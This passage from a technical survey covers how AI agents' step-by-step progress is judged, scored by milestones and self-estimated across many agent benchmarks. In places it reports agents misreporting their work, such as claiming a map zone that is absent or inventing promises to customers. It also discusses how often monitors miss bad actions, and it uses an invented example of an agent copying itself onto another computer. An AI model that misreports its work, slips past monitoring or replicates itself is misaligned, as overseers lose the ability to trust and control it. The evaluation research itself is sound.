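The sum favours long runs, so D ties with C although D failed. The minimum gives A, B and D the same score. It suits mathematical proofs, where one uncorrected mistake usually ruins the answer, better than agents that can notice and fix mistakes. Ranking by first error also ignores B's recovery, so it puts D above B. The mean orders these four runs sensibly, but an agent that made one correct lookup and then stopped would score a perfect 1.00.

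Of the five agents whose runs Fan and colleagues collected, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps. It tended to stop early on difficult tasks. A stronger agent that keeps working after a mistake gets another −1 for every step that depends on the mistake, so continuing can make it look worse. A higher share of correct steps is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better than another, unless their runs are of similar length.

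### How accurate the labels are

The 8,509 labelled steps in AgentProcessBench come from 1,000 runs, in which five agents each attempted 200 tasks. Half of the tasks are from BFCL and τ²-bench. The others are from HotpotQA and GAIA, whose questions require searching for information. Two experts labelled each run independently. They agreed on 89.1% of the steps and settled the rest by discussion.

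The experts could consult draft labels from three language models, as well as the official solutions. To check whether the drafts had influenced the experts, Fan and colleagues had other annotators relabel 100 runs without them. The new labels matched the old ones on 84.06% of steps. A judge that agreed with the benchmark on much more than 85% to 90% of steps would agree with it more often than people agree with each other.

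Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as judges. Step accuracy is the share of all steps on which the judge's label matches the human label. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the judge picks the right step as the first −1, or correctly finds no error. Some models have a "thinking" version, which reasons at length before it answers.

| Judge | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
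| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 78.3% | 55.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.3% | 37.5% |

These step accuracies are less impressive than they look. The shares of correct steps that Fan and colleagues report for each group of runs imply that about 63% of all steps deserve a +1, which is the score a judge would get by always answering +1. Eight of the 20 models scored lower. On BFCL, the same strategy would score about 77%, and only two models clearly beat it.

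Finding the first error is harder because one early mistake can affect everything after it. A judge may recognize that the later steps are wrong without identifying where the trouble began. Long runs make this harder still. On the longest quarter of runs from each source, the models' step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points and their first-error accuracy by 11 to 22 points. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found a sharp decline on long runs when judges only had to pick the better of two complete runs.

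Newer models have improved on some of these judgements more than others. OSWorld-Pro has 67,264 human labels on the steps of 305 desktop tasks. It scores judges by macro-F1, which averages their performance on "yes" and "no" cases, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores badly. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, with a second human annotator.

| Question about the step | GPT-5.6 Sol | Human |
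|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal was the agent working on? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Was the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Did the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Did the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The model was nearly as good as a person at recognising a finished subgoal but far worse at recognising a step towards one. Part of the difficulty is that the question is ambiguous. If an agent adds a function to a program and introduces a bug with it, a reasonable judge could answer either way. But the human annotators faced the same ambiguity and still agreed with each other much more often.

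Strong models also disagree about where a failed run went wrong. *ReCast* (2026) gave 1,496 failed runs to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 and asked each to name the step that caused the failure. The valid answers were unanimous for 766 runs, and two of the three models agreed on another 346. People reviewed the remaining 384 runs, about a quarter. Models that agree may be making the same mistake, so the share of correct answers could be lower than the rate of agreement.

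### Leniency and exploration

The judges in AgentProcessBench gave too many +1s. Fan and colleagues examined the errors of the strongest closed model and the strongest open one, and found that both often approved steps that the experts had labelled 0 or −1, the open model more so. A judge with this bias gives a −1 fairly sparingly, but its +1 is only weak evidence that the step was useful.

GPT-5.6 Sol was similarly optimistic about whether subgoals were feasible in *OSWorld-Pro*. Human annotators considered the subgoal impossible in 15.3% of cases, for example because the menu option it required did not exist. The model judged it impossible in 9.7% of cases with no reasoning and in only 5.1% at its highest reasoning setting. More reasoning improved most of its other answers, but it does not always reduce leniency.

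Neutral steps were the hardest to label, and the judges usually mistook them for useful ones. The value of an exploratory step often depends on what happens later. Opening a file that contains nothing relevant helps if it rules out a possibility and the agent looks elsewhere, but not if the agent then opens the same file again. Fan and colleagues think this dependence on later events is the main reason for the confusion, and it is an even greater problem for a judge that cannot see the later steps.

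Models trained to score reasoning can err in the opposite direction. Qiu and colleagues tested three general process reward models on agents that analyse data. An agent may guess the name of a column, get an error message and then look up the right name. The reward models gave such steps low scores even in runs that ended with the correct answer. They also missed silent errors, in which the code runs but does the wrong thing. In one case, a reward model accepted a step in which the agent reported drawing a 5.5-kilometre risk zone on a map, although the zone was missing from the image.

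Using the reward models to choose among several runs gave better results than a single run, but no better than a majority vote over the answers. Qiu and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model, DataPRM, that can run its own code to inspect the data and intermediate results. It also has a separate label for mistakes the agent can correct. Using it to choose among runs improved results by 11.28% on the data-analysis benchmark DABStep. Access to the environment matters here because reading the text can't reveal that a shape is missing from a map if the text says the agent drew it.

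### Choosing among eight runs

Imperfect labels may still be good enough to pick a better run. Fan and colleagues tested this on GAIA, using the judge in several ways to choose among eight runs per task. One method takes the first run that the judge rates as successful overall. Another takes the run with the most +1 steps, and a third takes the run with the highest share of them. A two-stage method keeps the runs rated as successful, then uses the step labels to choose among them. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the chosen run was correct.

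| Judge | Two-stage | Overall verdict | Highest share of +1 | Most +1 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 64.2 | 56.6 | 54.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 58.5 | 56.6 | 54.7 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking | 50.9 | 35.9 | 49.1 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.1 | 47.2 | 45.3 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 43.4 | 37.7 | 47.2 | 41.5 |

Majority voting, which needs no judge, reached 49.1%. An oracle that always picked a correct run when there was one would have reached 77.4%. Adding step labels to the overall verdict helped every judge, but only the two strongest ended up well ahead of the majority vote. The best result was still 13 points below the oracle's.

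The sample is small. All the percentages are multiples of 1/53, so the test probably had 53 tasks, and the best judge's lead over majority voting comes to eight tasks. Fan and colleagues also ran a test without the rule that errors carry over to later steps, and the same caution applies to its results. The two-stage result fell from 64.2% to 50.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking and from 58.5% to 52.8% for Gemini, but rose from 49.1% to 52.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking. Their explanation is that the rule helps only if the judge can reliably follow an error through the run.

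### When a flag is not a detection

A common way to test a judge is to insert known faults into good runs and measure the judge's recall, which is the share of those faults it flags. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows that recall can credit a judge with catching faults it could not have seen.

The test uses a simulated support desk. A scripted agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, issues the correct refund or escalates the case, and replies. A program then makes one change to the run, such as skipping the eligibility check, and replays it. Every faulty run therefore has a matching clean run that differs only because of the fault, and nobody has to label anything. Mohammadi used 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six types of fault.

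Four types of fault leave the agent's final reply unchanged. Mohammadi gave a 14-billion-parameter judge only the customer's request and that reply. The judge could not detect these faults, because it read the same text as in the clean runs from which the faulty ones were made. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type, because it tended to flag certain replies whether or not the run was faulty. For example, it flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds.

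Mohammadi's remedy is paired discrimination:

share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean parents flagged.

A judge that flags 76% of the faulty runs and 76% of their parents has a recall of 0.76 and a paired discrimination of 0. The table gives results for all six types together.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, sees request and reply | 61% | 33% | +0.16 |
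| 14B, checks every step | 86% | 0% | +0.83 |
| 8B, checks every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

The 8-billion-parameter judge had the highest recall, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. The larger judge that checked every step was much better, and it caught every fault that left the reply unchanged. It was weaker at catching faults in the reply itself. In one type of fault, the agent adds an invented promise or claim, using one of four wordings. The judge caught one wording in all 8 cases, but the other three in only 1 of 42.

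A judge's performance depends on what the prompt asks for as well as what the judge sees. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step but asked it to assess only the reply, its paired discrimination on the four hidden types fell from 1.00 to 0.69. It still caught refunds of the wrong amount, but only 6 of 50 cases in which the agent used the wrong tool.

The judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, almost half of the judge's flags would be wrong. Real faults may also be harder to spot than inserted ones. Mohammadi had a language model handle 60 cases, and a rule checker found that it had stopped too early in 13 of them. The judge flagged only 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of 50 inserted early stops. The 7 it missed all ended with a reply that read like a resolution. The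 study covers one environment and two small models, so its percentages may not carry over to other judges, but the clean-parent comparison works for any judge.

A bug in the software around the judge can produce the same illusion. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, examined a program that converted runs into text for judges but omitted every tool call, which left 53 of the 60 judged steps blank. When the text ended at the judged step, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 20 of the 26 blank steps that were wrong and 22 of the 27 that were correct. Claude Opus 5 declined to answer at least once on every blank step. If the test had included only wrong steps, Luna would have seemed the better judge.

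### Judging before the run is over

The accuracy figures for AgentProcessBench do not directly measure online judging. The judge receives the complete run, although its prompt instructs it to assess each step using only the information available at that point. The experts who made the labels also had the complete runs, as well as the reference solutions.

After restoring the missing tool calls, Xia and colleagues made a more direct comparison using 30 runs from the BFCL and τ²-bench parts of the benchmark. From each run they took a wrong step that began a series of errors and the closest correct step before it. Each judge saw two versions of each step, one with only the run so far, before the tool had responded, and one with the complete run. It judged each version twice, and a flag counted only if both answers agreed. The table gives the number of steps flagged out of 30.

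| Judge | Wrong steps, prefix | Wrong steps, full run | Correct steps, prefix | Correct steps, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 22 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 19 | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20 | 21 | 7 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21 | 15 | 9 | 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19 | 16 | 7 | 4 |

Every judge found about two thirds of the wrong steps from the prefix alone. Seeing the rest of the run mainly reduced false alarms, but for Sonnet 5 it reduced correct flags just as much. Opus 5 did nearly as well without hindsight as with it. This is encouraging for online judging, but 30 runs is a small sample. The labels also came from complete runs, so some "wrong" steps may have looked sensible at the time.

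Pisupati and colleagues also tested judges that saw only the run so far, on customer-service and data-analysis tasks. Annotators who could read the whole run then reviewed 1,131 error flags. At a low reasoning setting, 41% of the flags from the open model GPT-OSS-120B were mistaken. At a high setting, 16% were mistaken and another 26% identified the right step for the wrong reason. To correct the agent, a developer needs to know what went wrong as well as where. The annotators reviewed only flagged steps, so the study could not measure how many errors the judges missed.

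### Judging from screenshots

An agent that operates a computer through its screen leaves a record of images and mouse clicks, which is harder to read than a list of tool calls. *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) contains human labels for 272 runs of such agents and for 346 selected steps. It defines a correct step as one that raises the chance of success and a wrong step as one that lowers it. The team left out most redundant steps because annotators could not identify them reliably. The team also favored good actions that were not obvious and bad actions that looked reasonable, so the test is harder than a random sample of steps.

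The most accurate of the seven models, GLM-4.5V, labelled 67.9% of the steps correctly when it saw the run only up to the step in question. Calling every step correct would have scored 52.6%. The model accepted 89% of the good actions but also 56% of the bad ones. Another prompt, which showed it the whole run and asked more detailed questions, made it stricter but not more accurate. It then accepted 66% of the good actions and 32% of the bad ones, and its accuracy was 66.9%.

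The team also combined three pairings of model and prompt and accepted a verdict only if all three agreed. This made the verdicts more reliable, with 82% of the "correct" labels and 85% of the "wrong" labels being right. But the reported rates imply that all three agreed on only about 45% of the steps and correctly flagged about 40 of the 164 bad actions. Someone collecting training data can discard the undecided steps and gather more, but a live monitor would have missed about three quarters of the bad actions.

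*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 judges' verdicts on whole runs with those of experts, using 1,302 runs by web agents. Every judge was right less than 70% of the time when it declared a run successful. The judges were models from 2024 and early 2025. A newer test on phone agents, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), tried six judging methods with five models on 931 runs and found that no method was consistently best.

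Lù and colleagues also asked the judge whether the agent had gone round in circles, perhaps the plainest kind of useless step. GPT-4o mini found 59% of the loops when it saw only the agent's reasoning and actions, but 17% when it also received the final page as a screenshot and as text. The loops it reported were more often real with the extra material (93%) than without it (78%).

Some mistakes happen because the judge misses a visual detail. In CUARewardBench, an agent that had to strike through a line of text missed the last few characters, but GLM-4.5V judged the run a success. In other cases, the screenshots don't contain the evidence. One agent correctly compressed an image to under 600 kilobytes, but no screenshot showed the file's size, so the judge couldn't confirm it, though a one-line script could have.

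## Can progress be counted in milestones?

A milestone is an intermediate state or result that counts as part of a task. When people write the milestones in advance and a program checks them, the count depends on ground truth, because the people writing them have to know what correct intermediate work looks like. For example, a script can check a file's size only if someone has already decided that the size matters. A language model can instead write the milestones from the user's request and judge whether the agent has reached them. Nobody has to know the answer in that case, but the model may be wrong about what the task requires or what the agent has achieved.

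### Milestones that a program checks

Early agents finished so few tasks that success rates hardly told them apart. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, therefore added a progress rate. For a task with K subgoals, the rate after step t is

r_t = the maximum, over all steps i up to t, of (1/K) Σ_k f(s_i, g_k).

Here s_i is the situation after step i, and f is 1 if that situation matches subgoal g_k and 0 otherwise. Putting a clean egg in a microwave has four subgoals: open the fridge, take the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. An agent that has only opened the fridge scores 0.25. The score is the highest value reached so far, so it can't fall if the agent later undoes its work.

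Four of the study's authors rated the progress of 60 runs on each of eight kinds of task without seeing the automatic scores. Their ratings had a correlation above 0.95 with those scores for every kind of task, so the formula matches people's sense of how much work an agent has done. However, an agent that makes more progress on average may finish fewer tasks. CodeLlama-34b had a higher average progress rate than the smaller CodeLlama-13b (30.0% against 25.8%) but a lower success rate (7.6% against 10.0%). Ma and colleagues explain that the larger model often failed to issue the "finish" command in tasks with tools. They consider the progress rate the better measure of overall ability, but a user who needs finished work would prefer the smaller model.

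Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built a scoring rule that favours finishing. Their 175 tasks take place in a simulated software company, and each has checkpoints worth a number of points. The score is

S = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × F,

where F is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. In one task, an agent has to manage a project's work schedule. It moves the unfinished issues to the next period (2 of 2 points) and notifies the people responsible (1 of 1). It copies the project's code but fails to measure how much of it the tests cover (1 of 2). It never shares a report (0 of 2) or responds to feedback on it (0 of 1). With 4 of 8 points, it scores 0.5 × 4/8 + 0 = 0.25. An agent with 7 points would get 0.44, and the eighth point would raise that to 1.

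The best model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% on average. The formula implies that it earned about a quarter of the available points on the tasks it failed. Programs grade most of the checkpoints, but 51 of the tasks also use a language model to assess work such as a written report.

Current benchmarks apply the same idea to much longer work. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, tested 17 models on 46 tasks, such as repairing a program that detects extreme events in climate data. The average run took 239 rounds of interaction and almost 90 minutes. A grading program gives each subtask a score r_k between 0 and 1, and the task's score is the weighted average

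R = Σ_k w_k r_k / Σ_k w_k.

The weights w_k are equal unless the authors decide that the final goal should count for more. Only 50 of the 782 runs reached 0.95, the threshold for a solved task, and 241 scored below 0.05. The other 491 made partial progress that a pass-or-fail score would have recorded as zero, including 90 near-misses that scored at least 0.75. Ranking the models by average score gave a similar order to ranking them by tasks solved (rank correlation 0.74).

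In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the same team (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models three hours for each of 77 tasks and ran the grading program every 30 minutes as well as at the end. Unlike AgentBoard's progress rate, the resulting score can fall when an agent overwrites correct work. Of the tasks that agents solved, they solved 42% after the first hour and 21% after the second. Hunyuan hy4, a model from Tencent, ranked fourth after three hours but would have ranked ninth after one, partly because it takes 141 seconds per step, compared with 23 for the fastest model.

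In 30 of the 77 tasks, the agent has to recreate a scientific or engineering program from examples of what it does. Li and colleagues ran the original program to produce test cases, showed the agent six of them and kept three hidden for grading. They gave partial credit on a six-stage scale. The average score was 0.653 on this scale but 0.221 with pass-or-fail grading. They take the gap as evidence that pass-or-fail grading discards a great deal of useful progress. The size of the gap also depends on how the stages are spaced, since easy early stages would produce a high average even if the agents were far from finishing.

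All these scores require someone to prepare the checks before the run. Xu and colleagues report that 20 people spent about 3,000 hours on their 175 tasks, or about 17 hours per task. Starting from a working program takes less time, but it still requires a correct solution to compare the agent's work with. A person who gives an agent a new task usually has neither the time to prepare checks nor a correct solution.

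### Milestones that a model writes and judges

A partial remedy is to write the milestones in plain language and have a model check them. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* gives each task grading notes that act as subgoals, and an LLM judge decides which ones the agent achieved. This reduces the need to write a checking program for every dataset, but the notes still have to be written before the run.

In *Web-Shepherd*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model for web agents, and the model writes its own checklist. They argue that web tasks need judgement at every step because best-of-N can be costly. An agent that makes eight attempts to book a flight may buy eight nonrefundable tickets.

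To collect training data, Kim and colleagues asked people to write instructions for real websites and demonstrate how to carry them out. GPT-4o turned each instruction and demonstration into a checklist, usually with three to five items. The items are deliberately coarse, so applying filter A and then filter B becomes a single item, "filtering", and an agent can apply the filters in either order. For each step of a demonstration, the team also collected up to five different actions that models had proposed, and used rules to remove those that were probably valid alternatives. This produced about 40,000 pairs of a good action and a worse one.

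On a new task, the trained model sees only the instruction when it writes the checklist. At each step it reads the current page and a proposed action, writes a short assessment, and gives each checklist item a probability of "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". With L items, the score is

(1/L) Σ_l [P_l(Yes) + 0.5 × P_l(In Progress)].

Suppose a checklist has four items. The first is almost certainly complete (0.9 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "In Progress"), the second is probably under way (0.2 and 0.6), the third may have begun (0 and 0.1), and the fourth has not begun. If "In Progress" counts as half, the items contribute 0.95, 0.50, 0.05 and 0, and the score is their average, 0.375. This score estimates the share of the work done, not the chance of success, although Kim and colleagues use it to choose actions.

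The first test was whether Web-Shepherd preferred the action a human expert had taken to four alternatives. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the 8-billion-parameter version ranked the expert's action first at every step in 85% of the runs, while GPT-4o did so in 15%. All the reported WebArena percentages are multiples of five, which suggests a sample of only about 20 runs. But the gap was also large on the bigger Mind2Web test, where Web-Shepherd scored 51% to 61% and GPT-4o, given the same text and a checklist, scored 5% to 12%.

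They then used the scores to guide an agent on 165 WebArena tasks. The agent proposed five actions at each step and carried out the one with the highest score. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Scoring model | GPT-4o-mini as agent | GPT-4o as agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini with a checklist | 24.2 | 26.7 |
| Web-Shepherd, 3B | 32.1 | 37.0 |
| Web-Shepherd, 8B | 34.5 | 39.4 |

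Removing the checklist lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate to 15.8% when it scored its own actions. But even with a checklist, GPT-4o-mini's guidance made the stronger GPT-4o's results worse. Web-Shepherd cost about a tenth as much as GPT-4o-mini and a hundredth as much as GPT-4o for the same number of judgements. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so the comparison may differ with current judges.

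A checklist written without seeing the website can be wrong. Kim and colleagues found that one of the three most common sources of error was invented items, such as a step that requires a filter the site does not have. No agent can complete such an item. The model also misread pages and gave low scores to exploratory actions, such as scrolling down to information that only appeared on the next screen. *WebArbiter*, a later reward model for web agents, criticises checklist methods because they break when a page's layout or wording changes and often approve actions that only look correct.

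Coding agents allow a more detailed list, because a model can read the code before it writes the criteria. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, generate a rubric for each reported bug. It can specify which files and functions the agent should find, what kind of change it should make, whether it should avoid repeating useless tests, and how many steps are reasonable. Each criterion c_k has a weight w_k, and a trained model estimates how well the run τ satisfies it:

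s(τ) = Σ_k w_k q(τ, c_k), with each q between 0 and 1.

An agent that fully satisfies a criterion weighted 0.5, half satisfies one weighted 0.3 and does not satisfy one weighted 0.2 scores 0.65. Han and colleagues' rubric generator takes the project's test suite as input, along with the bug report and the code, so it may have more information than a judge in a project without tests.

During training, the model scores only completed runs. The reward then combines the rubric score, s, with the test results. A failing run gets (1 − γ)s and a passing run gets γ + (1 − γ)s, with γ between 0.5 and 1. If γ is 0.7, a failing run with a rubric score of 0.9 receives 0.27, and a passing run with a rubric score of 0.1 receives 0.73. A failing run therefore can't receive a higher reward than a passing one, whatever their rubric scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, a 30-billion-parameter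 agent trained this way fixed 63.5%, compared with 61.1% when the tests were the only reward. It also used about 10% fewer tokens per bug.

Han and colleagues use the same model to guide the trained agent during a run. The model scores the run so far with each candidate action added, and the agent favours the actions that score best. This raised the success rate from 63.5% to 71.2%, which is encouraging because the model had learned from comparisons of finished runs and here had to judge unfinished ones. Making several complete attempts and choosing among them reached 69.9% and took 64 minutes per bug, compared with 37 for the guided runs. For a 4-billion-parameter agent, guidance added less than two points.

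### Estimating a success rate too low to observe

Milestones can also help estimate how often an agent completes a whole task. Safety evaluators may need to know whether a model has a 1-in-500 chance of doing something dangerous, and running the complete task a hundred times will probably show no success at all. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed dividing such tasks into milestones. Evaluators start the agent many times from the point where it has just reached one milestone and measure how often it reaches the next. For four milestones, the estimate is

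P(success) = P(m₁) × P(m₂ | m₁) × P(m₃ | m₁, m₂) × P(m₄ | m₁, m₂, m₃).

The vertical bar means "given that the agent has already reached". In an invented example, an agent has to set up a working copy of itself on another computer.

| Milestone | Attempts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs in to the computer | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Installs the software | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Starts the model | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |
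| Gets the copy to complete a small job | 100 | 2 | 0.02 |

The product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.002, or one success in 500 runs. If that is the true rate, 100 complete runs would all fail 82% of the time. The milestone estimate has a standard error of about 0.0015, and it would take roughly 920 complete runs to match that precision. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the last milestone, because its success rate is estimated from two successes. In 13% of such experiments, there would be no successes at that milestone and the estimate would be zero.

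In this case, the DeepMind method falls back on an expert, who looks at several actions the agent proposes at each step and picks one that makes progress. The evaluators then convert the amount of help into a probability.

Independent researchers tested these methods on ten tasks for which they could measure the true success rate. The tasks involved running commands, writing code and solving puzzles. GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 attempted each task and each milestone 100 times. The milestone estimates agreed well with the measured rates on nine of the ten tasks when the researchers counted a run as successful only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer in the prescribed order. When they counted any run with the right final answer, as a real evaluator would, the estimates were usually too low, and the true rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval for seven tasks.

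The estimates were too low because the formula counts only one route. If the agent in the example also succeeds in another 0.5% of runs by finding a computer that already has the software, its true success rate is 0.7%, more than three times the estimate. Such an underestimate is dangerous when an evaluator wants to show that a capability is rare. Fixing several bugs in a program has no natural order, and a web game can be built with many different tools. The independent researchers thought the method suited only a narrow range of tasks, such as one of DeepMind's own tasks involving a Bitcoin wallet, where it is hard to imagine another sequence of steps.

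The estimate also depends on where each stage starts. On the one task where it failed even with a fixed order, the milestone estimate was 0.1%, but the true success rate was 1%. Only seven attempts had passed the first milestone, and their work was poor, so the agent started the second stage at a disadvantage. When the researchers started that stage from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%. The expert method was even less reliable, giving an estimate of 5% for a debugging task on which the agent succeeded 30% of the time.

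Partial credit has the same problem with alternative routes. Ma and colleagues edited about 5% of AgentBoard's problems so that each had only one possible sequence of subgoals. The count is valid for the edited problems, but they no longer reflect the situation a real user would face. Xu and colleagues award full credit for sound final work even if the grading program misjudged an intermediate step. This works only when the final result can be checked, so a rubric like SWE-TRACE's can't be corrected this way on an unfinished run. If the rubric names the wrong file, an agent that fixes the bug somewhere else loses points for a good decision.

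### How much should each milestone count?

Counting milestones requires giving each one a weight, and equal weights are also a choice. In the invented example, an agent that has started the model on the other computer has reached three of four milestones, or 75%. But from there it completes the last one in only 2% of attempts, so a value estimate at that point should also be 2%. The last milestone is harder for this agent than the first three together, since it passes all three in 10% of attempts.

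One could weight the milestones by difficulty instead. The success rates multiply, so their logarithms add, and each milestone's share of the total logarithm can serve as its weight. The first three milestones then account for 37% of the task and the last for 63%. These weights apply to only one agent, however. If another agent completed the last milestone half the time and had the same rates on the others, the first three would account for 77%. Evaluators also need success rates to calculate the weights, and they can measure those on a benchmark but not on a task they have never seen.

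In practice, people usually set the weights by judgement. Xu and colleagues had each task's author assign its points according to importance, and a second person compared the points across tasks. Difficulty also affected the points. In a task that requires setting up a database, downloading the code is worth one point and starting the server is worth two. Building the program is worth three because the build fails unless the agent changes an obscure setting.

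Even a rule that seems neutral can contain weights. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark of web research tasks, divides each checkpoint into smaller evaluation steps and calculates several scores from them. Suppose an agent has to fill in eight prices in a spreadsheet, give the file a certain name and share it with a colleague. These three checkpoints have eight, one and one steps. Agent A names and shares the file correctly but gets only one price right. Agent B gets seven prices right but gives the file the wrong name and shares it with the wrong person.

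| Score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of checkpoints fully completed | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Average share of each checkpoint completed | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Share of all steps completed | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Agent A wins on the first two scores and agent B on the third, although nobody disputes what either agent did. Counting steps gives the prices eight times the weight of the file's name. Someone who needs the prices would choose agent B, while someone who must not send data to the wrong person would choose agent A.

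The ranking of today's best models can depend on weights in the same way. On the 30 program-recreation tasks in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.93 and its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.84. On the other 47 tasks, Sol was slightly ahead, 0.57 to 0.54. Li and colleagues give every task equal weight, so the recreation tasks count for 39% of the overall score and Astra leads, 0.69 to 0.67. If those tasks counted for less than a quarter of the score, Sol would lead.

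Some scoring rules don't let success on other parts of a task make up for failure on an essential part. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several websites, arranges its criteria in a tree and marks some as critical, and these act as a gate before any averaging. Such a gate could withhold credit from an agent that finds a hotel with free breakfast and a pool but in the wrong city. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench instead gives little weight to the simple checks an agent can see and most of the weight to harder hidden cases. Both approaches make it harder for an agent to collect milestones without finishing the task, a problem that becomes more serious when the score is a training reward.

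### Progress curves from a robot's camera

A robot folding a towel passes through many states between one milestone and the next, and its camera records them. Some researchers therefore train models to estimate progress from images as a continuous number between 0 and 1. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes this estimate as Φ(x_t), where x_t is what the judge can observe at time t, and defines the progress between two moments as the difference between their values. The progress over a whole run therefore always equals the sum of the progress over its parts. A judge that compares each pair of images separately lacks this guarantee, and might report three small improvements in a row but an overall decline.

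Ji and colleagues turn the curve back into milestones by recording the furthest quarter the robot reached. They also measure setbacks and stalls, which a milestone count leaves out. The "cumulative regret area" is how far the robot has fallen below its best point so far, averaged over time. Suppose the estimates at five moments are 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, perhaps because the robot dropped the towel and picked it up again. The furthest quarter is 0.5 and the highest value is 0.6. The shortfalls are 0, 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.12. A robot that rose steadily to 0.6 would have the same highest value but a regret area of 0. Another measure, the stagnation ratio, is the share of time steps in which the curve hardly moves.

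These measures are reliable only if the curve is accurate. To test it, Ji and colleagues collected 1,800 pairs of moments from robot recordings and asked various models whether the later moment was closer to the goal or further from it. Several reward models trained on robot recordings did better than both general-purpose models and image-similarity methods, especially on the smallest changes.

A progress curve can rise smoothly even when the robot is doing the wrong task. In *ARS*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) made 500 simulated recordings of a robot arm picking up one of two objects and putting it somewhere. They showed each recording to reward models twice, once with the correct instruction and once with an instruction to move the other object. The arm never approached the other object, so progress on the wrong instruction should have stayed at zero. With the correct instruction, the curves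 from a reward model named Robometer rose almost perfectly with time (average rank correlation 0.983). But with the wrong instruction, its curves still rose for 76% of the recording. Another model, R²VLM, gave the wrong task a peak score that was, on average, slightly higher than its final score for the right task.

Hu and colleagues' own system uses two language model agents instead of training a reward model. The first watches the recording and lists the events that matter to the task, and the second checks each event against the images before drawing the curve. With the wrong instruction, the system's curves rose for only 8% of the recording. It did nearly as well when it corrected Robometer's curves instead of drawing its own. The curves also helped choose training data. In a simulation with long household tasks, a robot trained only on the parts of recordings where progress rose succeeded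 13.7 percentage points more often than one trained on everything.

The system works only in hindsight, however, because it uses later images to interpret earlier ones. For example, the images may not show whether a gripper has grasped a screw until the arm lifts it.

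## Does the agent know how well it is doing?

An agent can estimate its chances of success from everything in its run, including reasoning that an outside judge may not see, and asking it for the estimate takes very little compute. But the agent may be wrong about how the task is going, and it may report work that its own tool results show it never did.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities

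The simplest method is to ask the agent for a confidence score. In *Last Step Matters*, the agent gives a score from 0 to 100 as the last field of every tool call. The score is for how likely the step is to find useful information, not how likely the task is to succeed. *Last Step Matters* also tests two prompts about final success. The agent answers one before each tool call, and the other is sent to the model separately after each step. All three prompts gave the same overall pattern.

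Another method uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens it writes. Suppose a command has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. Their product is 0.405, and their geometric mean, which does not penalise long commands, is 0.74. Scoring a whole run then requires a rule for combining the scores of its actions, as with a judge's step labels.

That choice can reverse the result. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested such scores with five models on BFCL and three parts of τ²-bench. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom support tasks, the mean probability of the actions had an AUROC of 0.73, but the probability of the first action had an AUROC of 0.23, far worse than chance. No rule worked in every case. One likely reason is that token probabilities measure how sure the model is of its next words. A model choosing between two equally good searches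 gives each a low probability, while a model that has misunderstood the task can write the wrong command with near certainty.

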